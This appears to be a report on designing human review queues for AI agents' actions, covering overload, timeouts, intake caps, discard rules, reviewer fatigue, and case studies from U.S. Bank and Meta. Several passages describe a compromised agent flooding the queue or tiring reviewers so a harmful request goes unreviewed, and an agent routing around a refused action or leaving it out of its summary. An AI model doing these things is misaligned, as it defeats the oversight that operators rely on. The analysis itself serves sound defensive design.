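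An approval can also be out of date by the time the agent receives it. A reviewer might approve an order for 100 parts at $20 each after the price has risen to $35. According to the same documentation, after a long pause the agent should check the price, the stock and the relevant policy again before acting, and confirm that it still has permission. If the request itself has changed, the agent should submit a new one.

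Sending outdated approvals back for another review is safe, but it adds to the queue. Suppose a team can do 40 reviews an hour, 32 requests arrive each hour, and a quarter of approvals go out of date before the agents can use them. Each request then needs 4/3 reviews on average, so the team needs to do about 43 reviews an hour. The queue grows, waits get longer, and more approvals go out of date. A harness can weaken this loop by tying each approval to the facts that matter, such as a maximum price, so that small changes elsewhere do not invalidate it.

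### Timeouts that turn waiting into approval

An agent that waits without a time limit may wait forever if the reviewer has gone home. AWS lists approval processes without timeouts as a common mistake and advises companies to pass the request to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default. A second reviewer helps when the first is absent, but during a general overload the request only moves from one full queue to another, and the safe default applies in the end.

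When an action is important enough to need approval, the safe default is normally not to run it without approval, unless stopping does harm. A company under pressure might let unapproved actions run so that work continues. Suppose it does this with the 20 agents, and requests expire after T minutes. If the queue is overloaded, most requests wait nearly T minutes, so each cycle takes about 10 + T minutes and the agents together send about 1,200/(10 + T) requests an hour. The team reviews 40 of them, and the rest expire and run without review.

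| Timeout | Requests per hour | Reviewed per hour | Expired per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 minutes | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 15 minutes | 48 | 40 | 8 |
| 60 minutes | 40 | 40 | almost none |

These figures ignore random variation, which would slightly raise the number of expired requests. If expiry counts as approval, the last column is the number of actions that run without a review. Shortening the timeout from 15 minutes to 5 so that agents wait less would raise that number from 8 an hour to 40. If expiry counts as refusal, the same number of actions don't run, and the agents are free to do something else.

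The harness must also remove expired requests from the queue. Suppose requests expire after 15 minutes but stay in the queue. If the agents send 48 requests an hour and the team clears 40, the queue grows by 8 an hour, and before long reviewers see only requests that have already expired. If the harness approves expired requests by default, all 48 actions an hour then run before anyone has looked at them. If it refuses them by default, a late approval may start an action that the agent has since replaced with another.

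### Refusing with an error

A harness can instead reject a request immediately when the queue is full. The agent can then move on to any other work that needs no approval. The rejected request isn't left pending, and the queue doesn't grow past its limit. This suits an agent with many independent tasks much better than one whose every next step depends on the rejected action.

Refusal does not get rid of the excess requests, though. Suppose 60 new requests arrive each hour at a team that clears 40, leaving 20 more agents without a place every hour. If they all retry once a minute, after three hours 60 agents are making 3,600 attempts an hour. They form a second, unordered queue that the reviewers can't see. When a place opens, it goes to whichever agent tries next, so an agent that has been trying for three hours has no advantage over one that has just started.

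Agents can space out their attempts, for example by doubling the pause after each refusal and adding a random amount so that they don't all return at the same time. This protects the software from thousands of pointless calls. It doesn't relieve the shortage of reviewers, and it can leave a place in the queue empty while every agent is pausing.

An agent may also look for another way to reach its goal. Designers often want this when a harness refuses an action because it is risky. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the automatic mode in its Claude apps blocks risky actions while Claude looks for another route. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer's engineering team that found at least one such refusal in roughly 10% of its session transcripts.

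When a full queue refuses a request, nobody has judged the action. An agent may treat the refusal as a verdict and give up something useful, or treat it as an obstacle and find a route that avoids review. The agent from the beginning of the report, which needed to download a missing library, might write its own replacement inside the sandbox, which could be harmless or could introduce a security flaw. Or, if a broad rule lets it run any Python program, it might download the library that way. The reviewers would never see a request, and their records would show only that the queue had once been full.

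The wording of the error can help with this. A useful message for the download might be:

> This command was not run. The review queue is full, and nobody has assessed it. Your request is on file as number 4172. You can ask again under that number after 14:30. Any other way of downloading this library also needs approval. You may continue working inside the sandbox.

The agent now knows the command had no effect, so it won't build on a download that never happened. It also knows the reason, which Codex provides too when a review times out. The number prevents a second copy of the request from entering the queue and lets the harness give older requests priority. The harness can estimate the time from the backlog. With the sentence about other routes, the refusal covers any way of getting the result the agent was after, not just this one command.

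An agent may still ignore the refusal message, so the harness should reject retries that come too early, and the sandbox has to block other routes to the same action. The harness should also report the refusal to the person who assigned the task, because the agent's final summary might not mention the skipped step.

### Limiting how much work comes in

Blocking and refusal deal with requests that agents have already made. An organisation can also limit the work that enters review in the first place. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, studied this for institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit and AI makes submissions cheap to write. Thorough review is possible only if

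V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items submitted in a period, L is the reviewer time that each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. (This L has nothing to do with the L in Little's law.) Dividing V × L by C gives the load factor measured in hours of attention, so the condition is that this load factor must not exceed 1.

Naito's Proposition 1 concerns what happens when the load grows by a fixed percentage each year while the organisation adds a fixed number of reviewers. Let g be the annual growth of the load, a the annual addition to capacity as a share of the original capacity, and s the initial capacity divided by the initial load. The load overtakes capacity at the time t, in years, when

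(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at)

If s is above 1 and g is above 0, this always happens exactly once. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the left side into a straight line in t and the right side into a logarithm, which flattens out, so the line must eventually cross it.

For the team that needs 48 minutes of every hour to review 32 requests, s is 60/48, or 1.25. If the load grows by 30% a year and the company hires no one, the team falls behind after about ten months. If the company each year adds reviewers equal to 20% of the original team, the team falls behind after about 2.3 years.

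A one-time increase in capacity postpones overload by less than most managers would expect. If the load grows 30% a year, doubling the review team postpones overload by 2.6 years (ln 2/ln 1.3), and even permanently cutting the load by 95% postpones it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth is more valuable, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before overload. If growth doesn't slow, the company has to expand its review team by the same percentage as its load each year to keep up.

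This part of the argument is simple mathematics and holds wherever growth is compound, which it may not be for a company's own agents. Naito limits the analysis to an open population of submitters and excludes settings where the institution controls the volume. A company decides how many agents it runs, so it can slow the growth directly, which a patent office can't do. Naito's condition applies again once agents can start other agents or any employee can launch fifty of them.

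Naito proposes capping the total time reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week. Reviewers give every item the time it needs and carry unfinished work into the next week. This protects the quality of the review but doesn't keep the queue short. If items needing 120 hours of review enter each week, the backlog grows by 20 hours a week, and after ten weeks a new item waits two weeks. To limit the delay, the organisation must also restrict what enters the queue. If demand grows at a compound rate and capacity doesn't, the share of items admitted has to shrink towards zero.

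The design restricts entry by giving each submitter an allowance and scoring each submission on things a computer can count, such as the pages and claims in a patent application. Submissions over either limit must take a slower, more burdensome path. In Naito's example, a person must wait two hours or more for each submission at an office that checks identity. Naito does not recommend this as it stands and includes it only to show that a path can work without anyone judging content. The burden has to fall on an identified person because submitters could otherwise open more accounts. This also applies to agents, perhaps even more so, because an agent can wait two hours with almost no burden on anyone.

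The score is included because a limit on the number of submissions encourages people to put more into each one. When the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. An agent limited to ten requests a day could similarly combine thirty commands in one script and ask for a single approval. V would fall and L would rise, but the reviewers would have as much to read as before.

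To estimate how much time the design would buy, Naito ran a simulation with 100,000 random combinations of assumptions. In the median case, capacity lasted until year 8 with the allowance and the score, and until year 5 with extra hiring and training alone. The difference largely disappears if submitters learn to evade the score within about six years. Naito acknowledges that the parameters are assumed, that nobody has tried the design, and that the condition V × L ≤ C has not been calibrated on any real institution. The three-year gain therefore depends on the chosen ranges and is a poor guide to what a particular review team would see. The finding about the allowance is more robust. If the number of items grows but the time per item does not, limiting the number is enough.

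### Why a cap on each producer does not cap the total

Some institutions have already limited how much each person may submit. arXiv, where researchers post papers before journal review, relies on volunteer moderators to check each paper before it appears. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced a stopgap limit of two papers per person per month, starting on 1 October 2026. arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they had produced almost 9,000 support tickets.

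In October the number rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was up 4.4% from the month before, whereas a number that doubles steadily over two years grows about 3% a month. The cap did not stop the growth, but one month can't show whether the cap slowed it, because nobody knows what the October number would have been without it.

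Another conference rule complicates the comparison. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had a deadline of 2 November and required authors to submit every paper to arXiv first. It lists 1,665 submissions, and arXiv's increase in October was 1,789. Many of the STOC papers would have gone to arXiv anyway, some in other months, but the requirement may account for part of the rise.

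The cap may still have helped the moderators. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which could delay other authors' papers by days or weeks. If those authors now send two papers each, the moderators may have less work even though total submissions have grown. That total measures V, but the benefit might be in L.

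arXiv also avoided a common mistake. As 闻乐 (2026) explained for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, the limit counts attempts, so a rejected paper uses up part of the month's allowance. This makes sense because a rejection takes a moderator's time too. A harness that counted only approved requests would let an agent resubmit bad ones without limit.

The main gap is that the limit applies to each person who submits a paper but doesn't cap the number of submitters. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit. Even if nobody does this on purpose, the total can reach twice the number of people who want to submit, and AI tools increase that number.

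STOC's limit is stricter in this respect. An author may appear on at most five papers, so co-authors can't avoid the limit by taking turns as the submitter. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list has 1,665 papers, which is above that range and about twice the earlier number, even though each paper also needed a video of an author explaining it. Most researchers presumably never wrote five STOC papers in a year, so a limit of five would do little to restrain them.

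The machine-learning conference ICLR limited each author to 20 papers for 2027. ICLR reported that fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded that number the year before. A second rule allows each author only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. In 2026 about 20% of submissions had no such reviewer, and about 40% of those came from people with several papers of this kind, so the rule would have affected at most 8% of submissions. The organisers expect the share to be much higher in 2027, but they worry that qualified researchers will lend their names to other people's papers. According to STOC's document, ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000.

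ICLR's second rule does contain a good idea, which also appears in the *2027 Author Guidelines* of CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Both conferences let groups submit more papers if they include someone who can review, which ties the number of submissions to the capacity to review them. A company could likewise let a department run more agents if it supplies more reviewers.

A cap on each agent has the same gap, and it is more serious because a person can copy an agent in seconds. A review team that clears 40 requests an hour can just handle 20 agents sending two an hour each, but 200 agents would send 400. The allowance should therefore belong to the people responsible for the agents, and the allowances together should stay below the reviewers' capacity. If eight departments share this team, each might get four requests an hour, for a total of 32. Even if a department starts a hundred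 agents, they all share its four requests.

Counting minutes of review would be better still, because a script with thirty commands takes longer to review than a single command. Those 32 requests take 48 minutes, which comes to six minutes an hour for each department. A department that runs out must hold its remaining requests until the next hour. It can choose which ones to send first, and it probably knows better than a shared review team which of its tasks are urgent.

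## Discarding items, and what then happens to the action

Even a team with sensible allowances will sometimes have a full queue, for example when two reviewers are ill on the same day, and the system may then discard a request. The harm depends mainly on whether the action runs anyway and whether the system records that nobody reviewed it.

Suppose an agent is tidying a company's database and asks to delete a table called "orders_old". The table looks unused, but the finance team reads it once a quarter, and a reviewer would have refused the request. The company keeps backups for 30 days. The queue is full, so the system discards the request.

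If the harness holds the command and records the discard, the table stays intact and the request appears on a list of unreviewed items. The agent's owner can resubmit it, and the company loses only some time.

If the harness holds the command without recording anything, the table also survives, but the agent may wait for an answer that never comes or carry on as if the deletion were under way. That does little harm here, because the deletion was a mistake. Losing a request to cancel a leaked password would be much worse, because the password would keep working and nobody would know the request had been lost.

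If the harness runs the command and records the discard, the finance team loses its table. The next morning, someone going through the list sees the deletion, asks the finance team about it, and restores the table from a backup.

If the harness runs the command and records nothing, nobody has a reason to look. The finance team discovers the loss at the end of the quarter, after the backups have expired. By then the agent may have deleted other tables for the same reason, since nobody corrected it, and the manager still believes that a person approves every deletion. This is the worst of the four outcomes for an action that needed review because it might do harm, because the company can't prevent the damage and finds out too late to undo it.

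An ordinary activity log doesn't count as a record of the discard, because the deletion is listed among thousands of approved actions. The entry has to state that the queue was full and nobody reviewed the request. A list of these entries can become a second queue. A team that discards 20 requests an hour adds 160 entries in an eight-hour day, which it is already too busy to read. Even an unread list is useful, because the manager can see from its length how many reviews the team is missing, and when the finance team reports that a table is gone, an investigator knows where to look first.

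### Choosing which items to discard

When 60 requests arrive each hour and the team can review 40, the system has to discard 20, but it can choose which ones. Suppose 1% of the requests are harmful, an average of 0.6 an hour, and reviewers recognise every harmful request they see.

| What the system discards | Harmful requests left unreviewed per hour | Which requests lose out |
|---|---|---|
| The newest | 0.2 | Those that arrive while the queue is full |
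| The oldest | 0.2 | Those that have waited longest |
| Those past a time limit | 0.2 | Those the reviewers don't reach in time |
| A random selection | 0.2 | Any request, with equal probability |
| Those with the lowest risk scores | 0.06, with a good score | Those whose risk the score underrates |

The first four rules each discard a third of all requests. If harmful requests are equally likely to arrive at any time, each rule also discards a third of those, or about one every five hours. The rules differ in how easily an agent can exploit them and in how long requests wait.

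Discarding the newest request is the simplest rule, since the system only has to turn it away. If the queue holds 20 requests, those that get in wait about half an hour. If the system instead discards the oldest request to make room, each request leaves the queue after about 20 minutes, either reviewed or discarded. Reviewers then see fresher items, which helps when they review actions already taken. Discarding the oldest is wasteful when agents need approval before acting, because an agent may wait 20 minutes and still not get an answer.

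Both rules are predictable, so an attacker who has taken over an agent can control which requests are discarded. If the system discards the newest items, the agent can fill the queue with harmless requests and then send the harmful one. If it discards the oldest, the agent can send the harmful request first and push it out with harmless ones. Either method gets the harmful action past the reviewers if the harness runs discarded actions. Random selection makes the outcome less certain, but an agent can still improve its odds by sending more requests. If it raises the total from 60 requests an hour to 600, the chance that reviewers see any particular request falls from two in three to one in fifteen. A limit on each department's requests would prevent this.

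Time limits make sense for requests that have become pointless, such as when someone has cancelled the task. Removing these requests first doesn't reduce safety, provided that the harness does not run the expired actions. A record of an action an agent has already taken doesn't become pointless in this way, since a table the agent deleted, for example, is still missing a week later. If the overload lasts, neither a longer limit nor a larger buffer helps.

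Selecting requests by risk score works better than selecting them at random if the score is accurate. Suppose the 40 highest-scoring requests in every 60 include 90% of the harmful ones. Reviewers then miss 10% of the 0.6 harmful requests per hour, or 0.06 an hour, which is about one every two working days. A random 40 would include 67% of the harmful requests, so the score is worth using only if it beats that figure. If the top 40 included only half of them, 0.3 an hour would go unreviewed, which is more than with random selection. This could happen if agents could influence the score, which is the same weakness as letting them write their own severity labels.

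The score should also reflect how much damage the action could do. A deletion with a 0.5% chance of destroying the customer database should be reviewed before a text edit with a 5% chance of introducing a typo.

### Reviewing some low-scored items anyway

If reviewers see only the 40 highest-scoring requests, they can't check whether those include 90% of the harmful ones. They don't see harmful requests that score lower, so they count no misses. If a new kind of harmful action appears and scores low, their figures stay the same.

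The team can avoid this by reserving 2 of its 40 hourly reviews for requests drawn at random from the lowest-ranked 22. The two requests that lose their guaranteed review ranked lowest in the top 40, so little is lost. Each low-ranked request now has a one in eleven chance of a review. If an agent slips ten harmful actions in among them, there is a 61% chance that a reviewer sees at least one, up from zero without the random reviews.

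Two reviews an hour come to about 320 in a month of eight-hour working days. If the score works as intended, roughly 0.3% of the low-ranked requests are harmful, and the team should find about one a month. If the score has become no better than chance, the team should find about three. A sample of this size therefore takes several months to show a moderate decline in the score's performance, but it would reveal a large failure fairly soon. The team has to sample from all the low-ranked requests, because sampling only those just below the cutoff measures something different, as an American bank's tests of its own alerts illustrate.

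### U.S. Bank's limits on alerts

Banks in the United States must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. U.S. Bank, the country's fifth largest, used software to choose which accounts its investigators should examine. The transactions had already gone through, so the review came after the action.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) describes two tools the bank used to raise alerts. One, called Security Blanket, scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer, added up the scores for each account, and raised alerts on the accounts with the highest totals. The other was a set of 22 rules, called Queries, for detecting particular signs of suspicious activity. On the vendor's advice, the bank set Security Blanket to raise a fixed number of alerts a month, instead of one for every account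 above a certain score. It cut this number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. The bank also capped the six Queries that usually raised the most alerts.

An account with a high score could therefore escape review because 500 others had scored higher. The bank based the caps on how many investigators it had, usually 25 to 30, and an employee noted as early as 2007 that this was "a risk item". The workload may have looked manageable to investigators because the software never raised the extra alerts. A manager who calculated the load factor from the alerts it did raise would have missed the overload.

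Another rule stopped Queries from raising a new alert on any account that had already had one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was and even if the earlier alert had led to a report. A consultant who looked at three Queries in 2013 estimated that this rule had suppressed as many as 6,000 alerts worth investigating. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) puts the figure at about 6,888. A company that muted repeated alerts about the same agent would make a similar mistake, because an agent that has recently caused trouble probably needs more attention.

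From 2007 to April 2012, the bank tested its caps by having investigators examine samples of Query alerts that fell just outside the limits. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, the tests regularly found that the bank should have reported more than 25% of the sampled transactions, and as much as 80%. FinCEN gives an average of 50% for the year up to November 2011.

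Some employees wanted the bank to review more alerts. In 2009 the head of the anti-money-laundering programme warned the chief compliance officer that a regulator "could very easily argue" from the tests that the bank should do so. The bank stopped the tests in April 2012 and kept most of the caps until 2013 or 2014. Staff concealed the caps from the bank's main regulator, and the chief compliance officer removed references to them from a presentation for the chief executive.

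After the regulator intervened, the bank re-examined old transactions without the caps and with other gaps in its monitoring closed. This produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering transactions worth about $719 million. The U.S. Department of Justice says the review covered six months, but FinCEN lists several reviews, each covering a different six-month period between July 2012 and February 2016.

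The re-runs led to one report for every eleven alerts, or about 9%, far below the 25% to 80% in the bank's own tests. Investigators sampled alerts just outside the limits, where the most suspicious of the discarded alerts were, while the re-runs also included alerts much further down. This is probably the main reason for the difference. Suppose a bank discards 1,000 alerts, and the 100 nearest the limit would lead to 50 reports while the other 900 would lead to 40. Testing only those 100 would give a rate of 50%, while reviewing all 1,000 would give 9%.

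The re-runs also covered different material from the bank's tests, which covered only the Queries. Only 1,528 of the 2,121 reports came from capped or restricted alerts. Of the rest, 431 concerned Western Union transfers, which the bank's software had not monitored when the sender was not a customer, and 162 concerned high-risk customers and cash services. For Security Blanket, the consultant estimated that a limit of 1,000 alerts a month instead of 500 would have led to 561 more reports between April 2006 and December 2008. If the lower limit applied throughout those 33 months, that is about one more report for every 29 extra alerts.

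When half the alerts just outside a limit deserve a report, the limit is much too strict, and the bank should have reviewed more alerts even if those further down were mostly harmless. A manager who saw only the 9% rate might have concluded that extra reviews were rarely worthwhile. However, applying the 50% rate to every discarded alert would have greatly overestimated how much the bank had missed.

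The re-runs covered 1.7 billion transactions in ordinary accounts alone. The bank could make these checks years later because the transaction records still existed. A company that deletes its agents' activity logs after 30 days could not do the same.

U.S. Bancorp, the parent company, admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $528 million, and the bank paid FinCEN another $70 million. Every review team with more alerts than time needs a cutoff. The bank was at fault because it could have hired more investigators, and its own tests showed for years that it needed them.

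### Meta's closing of user reports

Users of Facebook and Instagram can report posts that may break the rules of Meta, which owns both. The post is already public, so discarding the report leaves the post up. Meta told the Oversight Board, a body it set up to decide disputed cases, that it may close a report automatically if nobody reviews it within 48 hours and its software has not found a violation highly likely (Oversight Board, *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures*, 2024). Reports of child sexual abuse material are exempt.

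Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Image of gender-based violence* (2024) explains that Meta gives priority to posts that are spreading widely and to suspected violations it considers severe, rather than simply reviewing the oldest reports first. The reports that reach the time limit are therefore mostly those that Meta ranked low, and the 48-hour rule works much like discarding by score. But the cutoff depends on the workload, so a report that reviewers would reach on a quiet day might expire on a busy one, without anyone at Meta having decided that it mattered less.

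Meta's *Holocaust Denial Post* (2023) explains that the company started closing some low-priority appeals when the pandemic reduced its reviewing staff. The Oversight Board found that Meta was still doing so in May 2023, more than three years later. Meta replied in March 2024 that its automation was no longer connected to the pandemic and that it had changed the settings, although its systems still used the old COVID-19 label internally. Users whose appeals it closes this way receive a message calling the result a standard decision by its technology. They learn that the case is closed, but could easily think the post had been reviewed when the report may only have run out of time.

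In February 2023 a user reported a Facebook post with a photograph of a Syrian activist who had been imprisoned and beaten. The user reported it three times, and Meta closed every report without human review. Meta removed the post only after the Oversight Board took up the case. The Board suggested that Meta might not be prioritizing this type of violation. Meta also closed, without human review, a report about an alleged recording of politicians in Iraqi Kurdistan discussing election rigging, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board calls Meta's uneven AI moderation 'incoherent and unjustifiable'*.

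The 2024 decision covered two AI-generated images of nude women. One, on Instagram, resembled a public figure from India. A user reported it, Meta closed the report after 48 hours, and when the user appealed, Meta automatically closed the appeal as well. The other resembled an American public figure. Meta's software had already removed it, and Meta automatically closed the appeal from the user who had posted it. Automatic closing leaves a post as it was, so the first image stayed up and the second stayed down. The Board agreed that the second image should stay down, but a harmless picture removed by mistake would have stayed down too.

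The Oversight Board objected that users may not know their reports might never be reviewed, and that even a 48-hour wait can harm someone depicted in such an image. It considered asking Meta to exempt these images from automatic closing, but made no recommendation because it didn't know enough about how Meta used the practice across its other rules. It did call for careful risk assessment.

These cases show that Meta closed valid reports, but not how often, because the Board chose the cases and people presumably don't appeal about reports they have forgotten. Meta could estimate the rate by reviewing a random sample of closed reports. Human review would not always have helped, since two reviewers looked at the post denying the Holocaust and left it up.

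More recent decisions suggest that little has changed for the people who report posts. In the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, six users reported a fake video of destruction in Haifa nine times in all, but Meta's systems did not prioritize it for human review. Meta also sent the video to outside fact-checkers the day it appeared, but they never examined it because Meta routinely sends them more than they can review. The post received over 700,000 views.

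The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, from June 2026, concerned a video that a user said impersonated a friend without her consent. Meta's software flagged the video, two users reported it and one of them appealed, but no human reviewed it at any of these stages. When Meta's specialists eventually examined it, they restricted it to adults but found no violation. The Board disagreed and ordered its removal. A faster review would still have left the video up if Meta had read its rules the same way.

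It is unclear whether Meta still closes such reports at exactly 48 hours. In its September response, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), Meta says it is considering a separate category for these reports but does not promise that a person will read them. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act may force a change for some images. It requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid notice, so Meta can't safely let such a notice expire unread.

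The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* proposes a separate queue for reports of such impersonation, which humans would review within hours. While a report waits, Meta would stop recommending the post and prevent users from resharing it. This would sometimes hold back a harmless post, which the institute considers much less serious than spreading a harmful one. People could abuse the rule by reporting posts they just dislike, so Meta would probably have to give less weight to reports from accounts with a poor record.

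A company could treat its agents similarly. While the record of the "orders_old" deletion waits for review, the harness could let the agent continue reading the database but stop it from deleting anything else. The company could also keep the backup until someone has reviewed the deletion, even if that takes more than 30 days.

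## Reviewing less carefully, or handing review to a machine

A team with a full queue can also keep up without refusing or discarding requests by spending less time on each one. The team that receives 60 requests an hour and clears 40 spends a minute and a half on each. If it cuts that to 45 seconds, it clears 80 an hour, the load factor drops from 1.5 to 0.75, and the average request gets an answer in three minutes. The figures a manager normally watches all improve, even if the reviewers have stopped reading the requests.

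Nobody plans this form of degrading. Machine review and tighter limits on agents, by contrast, are deliberate choices.

### When reviewers stop reading

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. They worked with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

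The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode, which uses a second AI model, a classifier, to review actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Someone who handled 40 prompts an hour would reach the fiftieth in an hour and a quarter. Part of the decline may be due to who reaches the fiftieth prompt, since people who click without reading get there sooner.

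In this test, people rarely caught the commands that the classifier missed. They blocked 6 of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that the classifier blocked (15%). They approved the other 800. Together, the classifier and the people would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), six more than the classifier alone.

A team this inattentive could do more harm than an overflowing queue. In the earlier example, 60 requests arrived each hour, of which an average of 0.6 were harmful. A careful team that discarded a third of the requests left 0.2 harmful ones an hour unreviewed. A team that answers all 60 but catches only 13.6% of the harmful ones approves about 0.5 harmful requests an hour, and each is recorded as approved by a human.

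Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, which doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's machine reviewer, which examines every request it receives, approved 99.1% of Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. Other figures from Anthropic are stronger evidence of careless review. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written rules to approve shell commands in advance, often rules as broad as "any Python program". Sessions with either setting send few or no requests to a review queue.

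The experiment has limits. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and each saw only one planted command. Anthropic also ran the study while preparing to make auto mode the default. These limits can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 13.6% and 89%, but the human figure could be quite different for an engineer protecting a company's database.

### Commands are harder to judge than plans

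The same users who reject 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Many probably want a different plan rather than a safer one, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch danger, but it does suggest that they read what they are able to judge.

Commands are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had switched off approval prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed too little for an informed decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything in that script to run.

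In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested prompts that used everyday language and named the data, recipient or amount involved. People from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request. Most let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. The session was short and some of the actions were mild, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 13.6%. It fits the idea that people object more when a prompt states the consequence.

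Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. A harness that grants standing permission after repeated approvals could therefore do so for actions that people approved only because they were tired of the prompts.

### When checking less is the rational choice

Even a reviewer who never tires has a reason to check less when the queue is long. Bartolucci and Vivo, whose model supplied the load factor, also work out how long a sensible reviewer should spend on one piece of AI output while others wait. Let π (pi) be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the item contains an error, and K the loss if an error gets through. Let κ (kappa) be the reviewer's skill, meaning how quickly checking removes the remaining risk. Finally, θ (theta) is the cost of an hour of the reviewer's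 time, including the delay to everything else in the queue. After r hours of checking, the expected cost is

Kπe^(−κr) + θr

The first term falls as the reviewer continues and the second rises. At the start, checking saves κKπ per hour and costs θ per hour, so it is worthwhile only if π exceeds

π* = θ/(κK)

For an item above this threshold, setting the derivative to zero gives the best checking time, r = (1/κ) ln(κKπ/θ). Checking for that long reduces the item's risk of error to the threshold, π*. No item, checked or unchecked, therefore leaves review with a risk above π*.

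The cost θ of the reviewer's time rises as the queue grows. Careful checking lengthens the queue, and the higher θ then discourages careful checking. The model finds the point where these effects balance. In the model, reviewers check less carefully when a larger share of the items looks risky, even if no more items arrive. In the paper's example, where κ and K are both 2, this change raises θ from 0.43 to 1.32 and the threshold from 10.6% to 32.9%. An item with a 50% chance of error then gets 13 minutes of checking instead of 46.

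This doesn't justify approving a database deletion unread. If a missed error does a hundred times as much damage, the threshold at the same θ falls from 32.9% to 0.33%. But if managers judge the reviewer by the length of the queue, and the finance team bears the loss when a table disappears, the reviewer's own K is small and skimming is in the reviewer's interest.

Bartolucci and Vivo have not fitted the model to a real team, and they assume nobody places errors deliberately. An attacker who knew the threshold would stay just below it, so Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some checks random.

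If reviewers skim because other requests are waiting, a shorter queue should make them careful again, but reviewers worn out by fifty prompts need a break even when the queue is empty. Anthropic's testers had no shared queue, so habit or fatigue probably explains more of their results than congestion does.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending this reviewer all 125 deliberately difficult agent actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through. Turan assumed this fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and review was far from perfect even for the early prompts in Anthropic's study, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a real team would perform. It is more believable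 that each harmless request uses up attention the reviewer may later need for a dangerous one.

An attacker can exploit this. In the same simulation, a compromised agent sends 50 harmless requests before a harmful one. If the system forwards 88% of routine requests to the reviewer, the harmful request has a 40% chance of approval. If the system forwards only 26%, the reviewer is still fresh and catches the harmful request.

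### Redesigning the reviewer's work

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Attention fades during a long session, and over months people who only approve an agent's work lose practice at doing it themselves. This makes them worse at spotting its mistakes, especially the rare ones that matter most. The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who called this an irony of automation in 1983.

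The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train the next version on it. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards confident, oversimplified summaries, which are even easier to approve. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't show that it has happened.

Some of their remedies reduce the number of decisions. A company can specify what agents may do without asking, let software check whatever needs no judgement, and group related actions so that a reviewer sees the whole change at once. Other remedies, such as enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI, protect the reviewer. The authors would also stop rewarding people for the volume they approve, and keep anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. Managers could watch for review times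 that shrink while the approval rate stays the same, though the authors warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance.

Breaks protect reviewers but reduce capacity. If the team that clears 40 requests an hour takes ten minutes off in every hour, it clears about 33. With 32 arrivals an hour, the load factor rises from 0.8 to 0.96, and under the simple model the average time to a decision grows from 7.5 minutes to 45. Breaks therefore require fewer requests or more reviewers, or reviewers facing the longer queue will be tempted to skim again.

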